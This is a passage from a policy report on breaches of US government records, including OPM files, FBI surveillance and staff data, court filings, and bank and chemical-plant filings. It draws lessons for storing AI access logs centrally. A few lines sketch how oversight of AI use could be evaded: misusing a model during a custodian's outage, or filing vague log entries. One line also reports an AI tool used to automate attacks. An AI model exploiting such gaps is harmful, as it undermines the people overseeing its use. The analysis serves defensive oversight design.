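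There is some evidence that China has linked stolen datasets. Bennett and Hennigan (2015), in *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies*, reported that US intelligence officials had seen signs that the Ministry of State Security had combined the OPM and Anthem data with passenger records from United Airlines. No comparable report exists for Equifax or Marriott. Some intelligence officials believed that the Marriott hackers wanted to add to China's existing collections, but they were describing a motive, not confirmed linkage. Barr, in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment*, stated that the OPM, Anthem, Marriott and Equifax thefts "can feed" the creation of intelligence targeting packages, which is a claim about what is possible. Linkage would also have required cooperation between Chinese agencies, since prosecutors blamed the army for the Equifax theft,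 whereas many observers attribute the OPM theft to the Ministry of State Security.

Spy agencies could also use smaller and stranger datasets. In the Los Angeles Times' *China and Russia are cross-indexing hacked data to target U.S. spies* (2015), Peter Singer, a fellow at the New America Foundation, said an agency could match people with security clearances against the leaked customers of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and choose someone to blackmail. He did not claim that any agency had done this.

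### Evidence that anyone used the files

The strongest statement on the record came from William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official. In August 2015, Bennett and Hennigan asked him whether adversaries had used the information against American operatives, and he answered, "Absolutely." He was referring to several hacked databases together, so his answer does not show what the OPM files contributed. He gave no example, and the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China 'aggressively' identifying U.S. operatives* (2015) explains that the nature of the use was classified.

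Two unnamed officials told Bennett and Hennigan that foreign services had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives abroad. If the officials were right, the stolen data had done serious damage within a few months of the theft becoming public. But Bennett and Hennigan do not explain how the network was exposed or how the officials knew that hacked data had led to it.

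A month later, current and former officials, also unnamed, said that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the Beijing embassy, which is the best-known consequence of the theft. They described the move as a precaution to protect people whom the stolen records might expose, and the CIA declined to comment. The withdrawal is evidence that the CIA took identification by absence seriously, but not that China had identified anyone. It deprived the agency of experienced people in one of its most important posts, and it may have given China a further clue, because Chinese officials could see who had left early.

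In testimony that September, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies did not know specifically whose records the intruders had taken. He spoke only of the "potential" for identifying people under cover, but he expected the theft to keep causing harm for years.

In a 2020 Foreign Policy article, three former officials said that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence rapidly identified undercover CIA officers who flew into countries in Africa and Europe. In some cases, surveillance began as soon as an officer passed through passport control. CIA officials had no direct proof of how China did this, but they concluded that Chinese analysts had probably searched stolen travel, health and personnel data, including OPM's, for signs of intelligence work.

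The dates make that conclusion doubtful. The identifications began around 2013, but the known theft of the background files took place in July and August 2014, and the Anthem data was taken in January 2015. An earlier theft is possible, given OPM's missing logs, and a former counterintelligence executive told Foreign Policy that US intelligence knew of a first OPM hack in 2012. But China had other sources. By about 2010 it was building databases of flights and passenger lists, and it had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Between 2010 and 2012 it destroyed the CIA's network of agents in China through a flaw in their communications system, and captured agents could have described the officers they had met. The OPM files probably do not explain the first identifications, though they may have helped with later ones.

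Russia may also have benefited from the OPM theft. US officials concluded that Russian intelligence had identified some of the CIA's staff at the Moscow embassy, probably by noticing that their pay differed from real State Department employees' pay. The officials thought that the pay data might have come from the OPM theft and that China might have passed them on. The account illustrates how a detail that nobody thought of as secret can expose an officer working under cover. However, each step in it is a guess by people with access to secret evidence, and if any step is wrong, the OPM files were not responsible.

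Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, was less alarmed. He told Foreign Policy that officers already assumed that good tradecraft, not their cover, would protect their agents and operations, and he saw the theft as confirmation of threats they already knew about. When prosecutors announced charges over the Equifax breach in 2020, the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, saw no indication that anyone had used the stolen information, including against US officials, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Chinese Hackers Charged In Alleged Cyber-Theft Of 145 Million Americans' Data* (2020).

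### The FBI's staff data

On 22 September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters announced that it had breached the FBI and stolen data on many current and former employees. It gave journalists a sample of 5,000 lines and claimed to hold two to three terabytes. This incident was separate from the breach of an FBI surveillance system.

The sample of hacked FBI data shows how staff records can reveal who works on what. Reuters reporters counted the sensitive assignments in it, and The Straits Times published their figures in *Hacked FBI data has sensitive information about employees' intelligence roles*. Fourteen people had China-related roles, some of them in a unit that analyzes technology transfer. Nine worked on Russia and three on Iran or Hezbollah. Another 18 had jobs in interception, covert access or electronic surveillance, and 11 worked in human intelligence. The FBI had never disclosed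 that some of the units existed.

A Chinese intelligence officer with these names could check them against visa applications, conference guest lists and the online contacts of Chinese scientists in the United States. The sample also gave home addresses and emergency contacts, who are often spouses or children. Trevor Hilligoss, a former Army investigator who has worked with the FBI, said relatives may know less about protecting themselves. According to Gulf News' *FBI data breach puts agents and families at risk*, the files also named supervisors, which would show how teams are organized. They included the numbers some employees use for faster airport screening, which might make their travel easier to track.

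The FBI publicly confirmed that it was investigating an incident involving its recruitment site, FBIJobs.gov. Gulf News cites an internal memo in which the bureau acknowledged that hackers had stolen personal information, and another in which it assumed that they had taken such information on all its employees. Reuters verified the details of more than 22 people and matched the careers or titles of eight, but it could not confirm that all the assignments were genuine or current. Skepticism about the rest is reasonable. Sherman (2026) recalls in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* that the FBI had warned in May that the group's claims might be exaggerated, although that warning had also angered the hackers.

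No state is known to hold the data. ShinyHunters said that it would not publish the data and was not after money. ITPro's *'This kind of data has real utility in the wrong hands'* quotes Andrew Brandt of the security company Huntress, who worried that the group might sell the data to a government. A government could also steal the data from the hackers, who may protect it no better than the FBI did. The people named in the files therefore have little reason to feel safer because criminals, rather than a state, took them.

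### The Defense Manpower Data Center

On 16 July 2026, the Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC), the Pentagon's central personnel-records agency, discovered a flaw in one of its file-sharing systems. A small number of unauthorized users had been opening files there since October 2025, according to agency letters quoted in Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026). The unencrypted files held data on 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. They contained Social Security numbers and other details that varied from person to person, such as names, birth dates, contact information and military job specialties.

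The Defense Department confirmed those numbers and dates in September. It has not disclosed who the users were or whether they copied anything. Whittaker (2026), in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon*, describes the incident as a theft, and after nine months of access it is prudent to assume it was. When his article appeared on 7 October, nobody had publicly identified the intruders, so no state is known to hold these data either.

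A foreign service could use the job specialties to pick out, say, the linguists and signals analysts among three million people. It could then look them up in the OPM files to find their relatives and debts as of 2014. It could hardly identify intelligence officers by their absence from the exposed DMDC files, however. DMDC keeps records on more than 60 million people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026), and the exposed files covered about 5 percent of them, so a missing name does not suggest that someone works in intelligence.

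### Why proof of harm rarely becomes public

More than a decade after the OPM theft, hardly any of the harm has been shown in public. There is no well-documented public case of a foreign service using an OPM file to expose a named officer or recruit a named official. *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Massive Anthem Hack* (Commins, 2019) reports Anthem's statement that nobody ever linked any fraud to its breach.

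The absence of fraud does not rule out espionage. Criminals sell stolen identities or borrow money with them, and banks and victims notice. A spy agency that did the same would reveal what it held. When the Marriott data did not appear on criminal markets, investigators treated this as a sign that a state had taken them. The Defense Department has seen no sign that anyone has misused the DMDC data, but Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon gets pwned as breach exposes sensitive data* raises the possibility that the intruders are keeping them for later.

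When stolen records expose an intelligence officer, both his own government and the one that identified him usually have reasons to keep quiet. The service that identified him learns more by following him discreetly than by expelling him. If his own government notices, it will seldom say so, because that would confirm who he was, might endanger everyone he had met, and could reveal how the government found out. Some of the Chinese surveillance described in Foreign Policy was so discreet that US agencies detected it only with advanced technical equipment, which they would not want to discuss.

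Even governments often can't tell how an officer was exposed. An officer's cover can fail because of a stolen file, a traitor, a careless phone call or a face that someone remembers. Much of the damage also leaves no trace, as when a source stops replying or a promising recruit never turns up. Officials who blame stolen data may be protecting their agency, since a foreign hacking campaign is less embarrassing than poor tradecraft or a traitor on its staff.

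The lack of public proof is therefore weak evidence about whether such harm is rare or common. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing no proof by now would be 99 percent if such harm were rare and 90 percent if it were common. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should lower their probability that it is common only from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

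## Breaches of records that show whom a state is watching

Foreign intelligence services can use a state's staff records to help find its spies, and records of its surveillance to learn whether it has found theirs. In the United States, internet companies, telephone companies, the FBI and the courts all keep surveillance records, and since 2009 hackers have reportedly broken into systems at all four.

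### What a list of targets is worth

A list of surveillance targets is useful to a foreign intelligence service even if it contains no intercepted calls or messages. The service can search the list for its agents' names or phone numbers to find out which of them the host country has noticed. It can then bring those agents home, warn their contacts to keep away, or tell them to destroy evidence. It can also leave them in place and pass false information through them, which the host country will overhear and may believe.

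Suppose an intelligence service runs 20 agents in a country that is watching five of them. If the service breaks off contact with all 20, it gives up 15 agents whom nobody suspects. If it carries on as before, five agents lead the watchers to their contacts. If it then steals a list that names four of the five, it can drop or exploit those four, and the chance that any one of the other 16 is being watched falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent (1 in 16). An agent's absence from a target list is reassuring, and more so the more complete the list is, whereas a diplomat's absence from OPM's files was a reason to suspect him.

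The theft also casts doubt on intelligence the host country has already collected. Once the country learns of the breach, it can't fully trust anything it recorded after the intruders got in, because its targets may have known that someone was listening. If it doesn't know when the intrusion began, it can't tell how much of its earlier collection to doubt.

A service that acts on a stolen list risks revealing that it has one. If four agents leave the country in the same week, the host government will suspect a leak. A patient service would invent reasons for the departures or leave some of the agents where they are, so the host government may never learn how much damage the theft did.

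### Surveillance orders at Google

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and partly compromised the email accounts of human rights activists. Nakashima (2013), citing current and former government officials, reported in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* that the hackers had also reached a database containing years of information about US surveillance targets.

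Google had this database because it must carry out court orders for information about its customers and needs a record of them to do so. According to Wired (2013), the orders came from judges around the country. Some were classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs the surveillance of suspected foreign spies inside the United States. The Hacker News' *Chinese hackers who breached Google in 2010 gained access* (2013) reports that there were thousands of orders.

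The hackers were apparently trying to learn which Chinese operatives American agencies had under surveillance. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) explains that some of the orders could have revealed active espionage investigations of Chinese agents with Gmail accounts. Nakashima's sources described the hackers as Chinese but did not make clear how much the hackers had learned. Their apparent aim is some evidence that they worked for a government, because ordinary criminals have little use for the names of suspected Chinese spies.

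Microsoft acknowledged in January 2010 that the attackers had used an unpatched flaw in its Internet Explorer browser, but there is no full public account of how they then reached the surveillance database or how long they had access.

Google's first announcement did not mention the database. The company may have had no choice, since surveillance orders often forbid the recipient to reveal them. For the next three years, the public believed that the hackers had wanted source code and activists' emails. Google's best-known response, which was to stop censoring its search results in China, was unrelated to the database. A body that keeps secret records for the state may be unable to tell the public what it has lost, and outsiders then have no good way to judge whether it should continue to keep them.

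### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Google could expose only targets who used its services, but telephone companies hold records of many others. A 1994 US law requires them to build networks that can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. When an order arrives, the company enters the target's number in a "lawful intercept" system, which sends a copy of the calls to the agency that obtained the order. The system must store the numbers to tap, so someone who breaks into it may be able to read them.

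In 2024 investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into telephone networks around the world and reached lawful-intercept systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The breach also let the group target the calls of particular politicians, including Donald Trump and JD Vance during their election campaign.

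Shorouk News' *اتهام الصين بالوقوف وراء قراصنة اخترقوا شبكة لمكتب التحقيقات الفيدرالي*, an Arabic article based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, dates the operation to 2019 at the latest. American authorities took about five years to discover it, longer than the 33 months intruders spent in OPM's network. The group targeted more than 80 countries. In the United States it obtained a vast amount of customers' call data, unencrypted calls and texts of dozens of prominent people, and technical information about the networks that could help in later attacks. US and allied security agencies reported in August 2025 that the hackers had got in mainly by exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment.

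It is less clear what the group took from the wiretap systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had obtained information from systems that handle federal wiretap requests. That information could be anything from a few records to a full list of tapped numbers.

The companies mainly responded by trying to remove the intruders, and people disagree about whether they succeeded. Some of the companies and some US officials said the breach was contained, while others said the weaknesses remained. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* reports warnings from Democratic lawmakers and some FBI officials that the companies had never fully removed the group. If so, new wiretap orders may have been exposed even after the breach became public.

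In December 2024, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps. This encryption keeps an intruder in the telephone network from reading messages or listening to calls, but it does not hide a target's number in the lawful-intercept system, because the telephone company must be able to read that entry.

### The FBI's pen-register system

A pen register records the numbers a telephone line dials, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. Their modern versions also collect internet addresses and some routing data, but not the content of any communication. To get an order for either, investigators only have to certify that the results are likely to be relevant to an investigation, whereas a wiretap requires probable cause. Investigators therefore often use pen registers early in a case, and stolen results could warn a suspect before investigators know much about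 him.

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from a system that stored these results, which officials call returns. The Associated Press (2026) obtained the bureau's notice to Congress, which described the system as unclassified. The system also held personal information about the subjects of FBI investigations.

Other accounts describe a more sensitive network. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) cites a source who said the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) also refers to the networks the FBI uses for wiretaps and other surveillance. These accounts and the notice could both be accurate if the system in the notice was part of that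 larger network. The notice is better evidence of what the intruders reached because it came from the FBI in writing, but it does not rule out a wider breach.

According to the notice, the intruders used the infrastructure of a commercial internet service provider's vendor to get past the FBI's security controls. The hackers who breached OPM had also entered through an outside company, using a contractor's stolen login. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) cites a Fox News report that the later breach affected FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters.

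People familiar with the breach told Nextgov/FCW that it had exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. A foreign service would recognize its own agents' numbers on the list, even if it could not identify the others. It could also use the call records to work out who else the FBI might have noticed. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official now at the security company Trellix, said that such data could show a service whom to cut ties with or bring back, and whether an asset was compromised.

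The FBI has not named the intruders. Several news organizations reported that officials suspected China, but Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm the link. Politico pointed out that the method somewhat resembles Salt Typhoon's campaign. This is weak evidence that Salt Typhoon was responsible, because other Chinese groups also attack through telecommunications companies. The FBI had also not disclosed how long the intruders might have been inside (Thomas, 2026).

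The FBI told Congress about the suspicious activity on 4 March, 15 days after it began investigating. Around the same time, the White House called a meeting with officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On 23 March, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident". Federal law reserves this term for incidents that are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or that put personal information at significant risk. The agency must notify Congress within seven days of classifying an incident this way. The FBI opened a criminal investigation, and the Justice Department set up a working group on cyber resilience.

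The FBI did better than OPM in that it had logs and someone noticed that they looked wrong. But it may do less well in future. Current and former officials told Reid and colleagues that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, had pushed out experts who oversaw the bureau's response to Salt Typhoon, along with some of its senior IT officials.

### Sealed filings in the federal courts

Judges have to approve most searches and wiretaps, so the courts accumulate their own records. Lawyers file documents in a system called Case Management/Electronic Case Files. Most of these documents are public, and people read many of them through a linked service called PACER. Judges seal others, such as arrest warrants that the police have yet to carry out and indictments of people who do not know they face charges.

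These files can be more damaging than a list of phone numbers because investigators applying for a search warrant have to tell the judge why they suspect someone. A spy who reads the application may learn how investigators found him, and perhaps which of his associates is talking to them.

Intruders reached the federal courts' filing system in early 2020. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which runs the judiciary's central services, announced an "apparent compromise" in January 2021. In 2022 Jerrold Nadler, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said that "three hostile foreign actors" had targeted the system and called the breach startling in its breadth and scope. He did not publicly identify the actors. According to FedScoop's *Federal courts to ramp up filing system security after 'recent escalated cyberattacks'*, he treated this breach as separate from the SolarWinds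 hack, in which intruders used a software company's products to enter many federal agencies. The Administrative Office had referred to newly discovered vulnerabilities, but it did not publish how the intruders got in or how long they had access.

As a first remedy, the Administrative Office promised that the courts would keep highly sensitive documents on a "secure stand-alone computer system" and no longer upload them to the main one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Congress Warns of US Court Records System Breach*. Senator Ron Wyden accused the judiciary of hiding serious national security consequences from the public and many members of Congress. Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's national security division, declined to say whether the breach had affected any cases.

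Over the next few years the judiciary appointed a chief information officer, extended multifactor login and began to introduce a zero-trust network, which congressional investigators had recommended after the OPM theft. But Politico reported on 6 August 2025 that hackers had breached the filing system again. Politico's sources feared that the hackers had learned the identities of confidential informants. The next day the judiciary acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks" on the system but did not confirm the details.

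The stand-alone computers had evidently not solved the problem. They were for highly sensitive documents, and many other sealed filings must have stayed in the main system, since the courts needed to move them in 2025. The main system was also old. Misra and Satter (2025), in *US federal court filing system breached in sweeping cyberattack, Politico reports*, recall that earlier that year Judge Amy St. Eve had told lawmakers that many of the judiciary's systems no longer met modern security standards. Chief Judge Mark Davis of the Eastern District of Virginia said the design was a problem because members of the public connect directly to the system that holds the sealed documents.

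How the intruders got in during the 2025 breach and how long they had access are not public. The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. When reporters asked President Trump about Russia's alleged role, he answered, "Are you surprised?" His answer suggests that he believed the report, but it is not an official attribution.

After the second breach, several courts returned to paper (Polantz and Graef, 2025, *Federal courts go old school to paper filings after hack*). The Eastern District of Washington accepted sealed documents only on paper. The Southern District of Florida required lawyers to deliver them in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT". Maryland's federal court took them by hand or by mail. In late July, before the breach became public, Davis had ordered his court to accept sensitive filings only on paper. The Eastern District of New York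 kept electronic filing but moved it to a separate website.

A hacker cannot copy a paper file from abroad, and a burglar who broke into one courthouse would get only that courthouse's files. But the change did not protect sealed documents that intruders had already copied, and it fails if a clerk scans the pages onto a networked computer. Each court also sets its own rules, and the courts that had announced changes by mid-August handled only a small portion of the federal judiciary's business.

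State courts have a similar problem. In September 2026 Thomson Reuters announced that a cyberattack on its court-management software had affected files associated with courts in 11 states, the US Virgin Islands and Canada, and might have exposed sealed documents (Eslinger, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Cyberattack Hits North American Courts*). The courts are legally separate, but they shared a supplier, so one attack on its software put records from all of them at risk.

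### The National Crime Information Center

In November 2026 hackers apparently broke into another FBI system, the National Crime Information Center. Police across the country use this database to look up fugitives, missing people, outstanding warrants, criminal records and stolen property. CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) broke the news, citing two people briefed on the investigation. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that cited another unnamed source. Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026) dates the attack to Thursday, 19 November.

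Little of this is officially confirmed. The FBI has not commented publicly on the intrusion. The government came closest to confirming it when President Trump told Fox News that he had been briefed on it and that it was "not good". Nobody has said publicly how the hackers got in, how long they were there or whether they copied anything.

On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China. According to Raw Story's *China likely breached FBI as expert fuels hacking tool with Nvidia chips* (2026), some officials and security experts told the newspaper that the hackers had probably used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. In The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy rejects the accusation, and the FBI declines to comment. The attribution may well change, because it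 came two weeks after the intrusion and relies on unnamed sources.

A foreign intelligence service would learn little about American counterintelligence from much of the database, because it mostly concerns ordinary crime and many of the people in it know that the police want them. The database would be more useful for checking whether a warrant existed for a particular agent. An intruder might also change the records. A former FBI official quoted in WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026) was less concerned about hackers reading the database than about whether officers could still rely on it. If someone deleted a warrant, an officer who stopped the wanted person for speeding might let him drive away. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a record.

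### How target lists compare with AI access logs

An AI access log would resemble a surveillance record in form. A pen-register return links a person's phone line to the numbers it called, and the invented log entry for J. Marsden links him to an unreleased model and a search for flaws in pump-control software. Both are mostly metadata, but a thief could learn something valuable from either without hearing a call or reading a prompt.

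Such records are easy to underprotect because they contain little content. The FBI kept its pen-register returns on an unclassified system, although some might have shown a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the bureau had identified. A custodian of access logs could make the same mistake by treating them as routine administrative data.

Surveillance targets are often the adversary's own agents. The adversary already knows their names and numbers, so it can search a stolen list in minutes and act the same day. An access log lists researchers, managers, outside testers and officials, and a foreign service may never have heard of most of them. It would have to work out who they are, decide which are worth approaching, and then persuade, blackmail or hack them. Any of these steps could fail. In this respect, a stolen access log would be more like the OPM files than a list of wiretaps.

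The two kinds of breach also differ in whether the people named in the records can be warned. A custodian that lost an access log could warn them and help them protect themselves, but the FBI cannot warn the targets of its surveillance because it wants to keep that surveillance secret from them. It can only change its methods and end some investigations, without knowing which of the others still work.

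Some sessions in an access log might nevertheless be the adversary's, because a foreign service could recruit a developer's employee or take over his account. The service could not learn from the log alone whether anyone suspected him, since the log lists every user with privileged access. It could learn this from the reviewers' notes, which record whose sessions seem suspicious. If the custodian stored those notes with the logs, an intruder who copied the archive would also get a list of surveillance targets, and a foreign service could check whether the employee was on it. The custodian should therefore keep the notes on a separate system, under different credentials, and let fewer people read them.

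## Breaches of what companies are required to file with the state

Under central custody, private companies' AI access logs would end up with the state. Chemical plants, banks and stockbrokers already have to give sensitive records to US agencies. Since 2023, hackers have broken into three of these agencies, and an employee of a fourth emailed confidential files to a personal account.

### Security plans for chemical plants

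From 2007 to 2023, American plants that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report to the government under an anti-terrorism program. They filed through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also advises other agencies and companies on computer security. An intruder broke into the system on 23 January 2024.

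CISA (2024) wrote to the companies to list what the intruder might have reached. Each plant had filed a survey of its chemicals and how it stored them, and high-risk plants had also filed an assessment of their weak points and a plan for protecting them. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, these documents could describe a plant's fences, locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls, and give the locations of its security features. A saboteur with all of a plant's documents would know what to attack and what defenses to expect.

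The system also held data on employees and visitors whose details the companies had submitted for terrorism checks before letting them into restricted areas. Each entry had at least a name, a birth date, and either citizenship or gender, and some had aliases or passport numbers. An AI access log would similarly list the people a company trusted with something dangerous.

The intruder took over an Ivanti device that handled remote connections, installed a webshell (a program for running commands on a machine through a web page), and used it several times over two days. On 26 January CISA noticed suspicious activity and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data or got beyond the device. CISA had encrypted all the data and kept the keys out of reach of that kind of access.

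Encryption probably helped more here than it would have at OPM, where the intruders had administrators' accounts. The intruder in the chemical system controlled only a device at the edge of the network and had three days to get further, compared with eleven months at OPM. But CISA was investigating its own breach, and finding no evidence of theft does not prove that none took place. Even without such evidence, the breach was a "major incident" under federal law because of the number of people and companies at risk.

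The companies had no official warning until almost five months after the intrusion. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes CISA's letter of 20 June as its first official disclosure. The press had first reported the incident in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA, like OPM, had kept old files on a connected system. By the time of the letter, the filings were up to 17 years old, and none was newer than July 2023.

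CISA could not write to the people whose names companies had submitted for checks, because it had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked the companies to notify them or to supply contact details so that it could, but the companies were not required to do either and were not paid for it. Leaving addresses out of the database gave a thief less to steal but made it harder to warn the victims. A custodian of access logs could avoid this problem by requiring developers, who know how to reach their own staff, to pass on warnings.

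### The Comptroller of the Currency's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, regulates more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets. Its examiners see confidential bank documents. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, hackers read the OCC's email from May 2023 until February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the agency to suspicious activity. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* dates the start to June 2023. By either account, the hackers had access for at least 20 months.

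The hackers got into more than 100 accounts and are thought to have accessed more than 150,000 emails. The OCC acknowledged that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used to examine and supervise them. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* adds that the emails may have described banks' cyber defenses and weaknesses. They may also have included the contents of National Security Letters, in which the FBI demands records for terrorism and espionage investigations. A foreign intelligence service could use such letters, like the surveillance orders at Google, to check whether American investigators had noticed its agents.

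Examiners' inboxes had accumulated copies of what banks sent, so the hackers did not need to break into a central archive. A custodian of access logs could lose much of their contents in the same way if its reviewers emailed extracts to one another, even if it guarded its main database well.

In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Its sources were unnamed, and both banks declined to comment. S&P Global Market Intelligence, citing media reports, lists Bank of America among the banks that had paused some electronic sharing, but Bursztynsky's *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* describes it as moving to channels it considered more secure. The banks were worried about their own networks, since a hacker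 could use an assessment of a bank's weak points to decide where to attack.

### How a breach reduces what an overseer receives

A bank can't simply refuse an examiner's lawful request, but it often has some say in how quickly and in what form it answers, and in how much it volunteers. S&P Global Market Intelligence mentions paper and flash drives as less efficient alternatives to electronic sharing. An examiner can search a spreadsheet or compare it with another bank's in minutes, but the same work with printouts might take days, and some of it would probably not get done.

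After a breach, a regulator is likely to stop receiving the most sensitive voluntary documents first, and these may be the ones it most needs. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to volunteer a detailed assessment of its cyber defenses. Sharing it would save the bank $100,000 in answering further questions, but a leak would cost it $5 million. If the bank thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a leak, its expected loss is $50,000, so it shares the document. After a breach at the regulator, the bank raises its estimate to 4 percent. The expected loss is now $200,000, so it withholds the document. It would still share a less sensitive document that also saved it $100,000 but would cost only $1 million if leaked, because the expected loss on that one is $40,000.

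A legal duty to file would not fully solve this problem. Suppose AI developers had to send their access logs to an agency that had recently lost some in a breach. A developer could not lawfully leave out J. Marsden's session with the unreleased model, but it could give the purpose as "security research" and omit the pump-control software. The entry would be accurate but nearly useless to a reviewer. The developer could defend the vague entry as a precaution, since it would also be less useful to a thief, and the agency would find it hard to tell whether the developer was being careful or hiding something.

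No public account shows how long the banks' pauses lasted or whether the OCC missed a problem because of them. The case is good evidence that large companies will change how they share information after a breach, but the effect on supervision is unknown.

### The intrusion at FinCEN

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects reports that banks, brokerages, casinos and other businesses must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law against money laundering. The most sensitive are suspicious activity reports, which investigators use in criminal, tax and national security cases. A spy with access to them could check whether a bank had reported his payments. FinCEN also keeps a database of companies' ultimate owners, which could help him learn whether anyone had connected him to a front company.

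On 24 November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to "a limited subset of its systems". A spokesperson said investigators currently believed there was no evidence of any breach of the Bank Secrecy Act or ownership databases (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). The FBI and CISA had joined the investigation, and no hackers had claimed responsibility.

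FinCEN's statement may turn out to be right, but it came very early. Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, points out that the agency had not said which systems the intruder entered, how, or for how long, or whether anyone had taken or altered data. OPM also played down its losses at first, while an intruder it had not noticed was copying the background files.

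The intrusion disrupted reporting even if nobody read the databases. FinCEN took some systems offline and gave affected companies more time to file. Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, infers from the terms of that order that the disruption hit Secure Data Transfer Mode, a channel for bulk reports, and some of the services for reporting who owns a company. Filings due between 18 November and 29 December could arrive as late as 30 December, so a report due on 18 November could be 42 days late. The starting date also suggests that the trouble began at least six days before FinCEN announced it. The main filing website stayed up, and banks could still use a telephone hotline for urgent reports.

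The OCC received less information because banks stopped trusting it, whereas FinCEN had to close part of its intake. A central custodian of access logs might also have to stop accepting entries after a breach. Each developer would then have to store its entries until the custodian reopened, and nobody outside the company would be checking them during those weeks. Someone planning to misuse a model would have good reason to wait for such a gap or to cause one.

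### Loss through an authorized employee

In February 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders and other financial companies, learned that an employee, who has since left, had sent records to a personal email account. The 14 emails contained confidential information on 45 financial institutions and personal data from seven of them. Two spreadsheets covered about 256,000 customer accounts at one institution and included customers' names and account numbers used only for particular transactions. The bureau told Congress in March, and the public found out in April.

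Encryption and two-factor login do not stop an employee who has permission to open the files. Software that checks outgoing messages, like the program OPM later installed to catch Social Security numbers, might have blocked the spreadsheets, but it can't stop someone from photographing a screen. Letting each employee see fewer records is safer. No public evidence links a foreign intelligence service to this case, but such a service might find it easier to bribe or blackmail one reader of a central archive than to break into it.

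The loss also gave the bureau's political opponents an argument against it. Shortly afterwards, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Byron Donalds introduced a bill to abolish the bureau.

### A central record of securities trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, ordered it created in 2012. Until then, regulators had relied on scattered records and could not follow an order from one market to another. The stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, run the system jointly. Their staff and SEC staff can search it.

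Under the plan that the SEC approved in 2016, brokers had to report each customer's name, address, birth date and Social Security number. The system was to keep these data apart from the trades and show them only to regulators with special permission. Critics did not think this was enough. SIFMA (2025), a securities industry trade association, says it had raised concerns for a decade. In October 2019 Michael Crapo, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the exchanges' request to leave out Social Security and account numbers, according to Markets Media's *Senate Still Frets About CAT Privacy* (2019). Another trade group, the American Securities Association, warned that a criminal who knew a customer's name, address and recent trades could impersonate the customer and get into the account.

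The SEC gave way in stages, and each stage made something harder for investigators.

| SEC decision | What it removed | What investigators lost |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers | Little, because names, addresses and birth years remained |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of people with a Social Security or taxpayer number | The ability to see at once who had placed an order |
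| January 2026 | The same details for foreigners and companies, companies' tax numbers, and the personal data already stored | Immediate identification of the remaining customers |
| March 2026 | The duty to keep data older than three years, and some search functions | Older trades, once the operators delete them, and some convenience in searching |

### How codes replaced Social Security numbers

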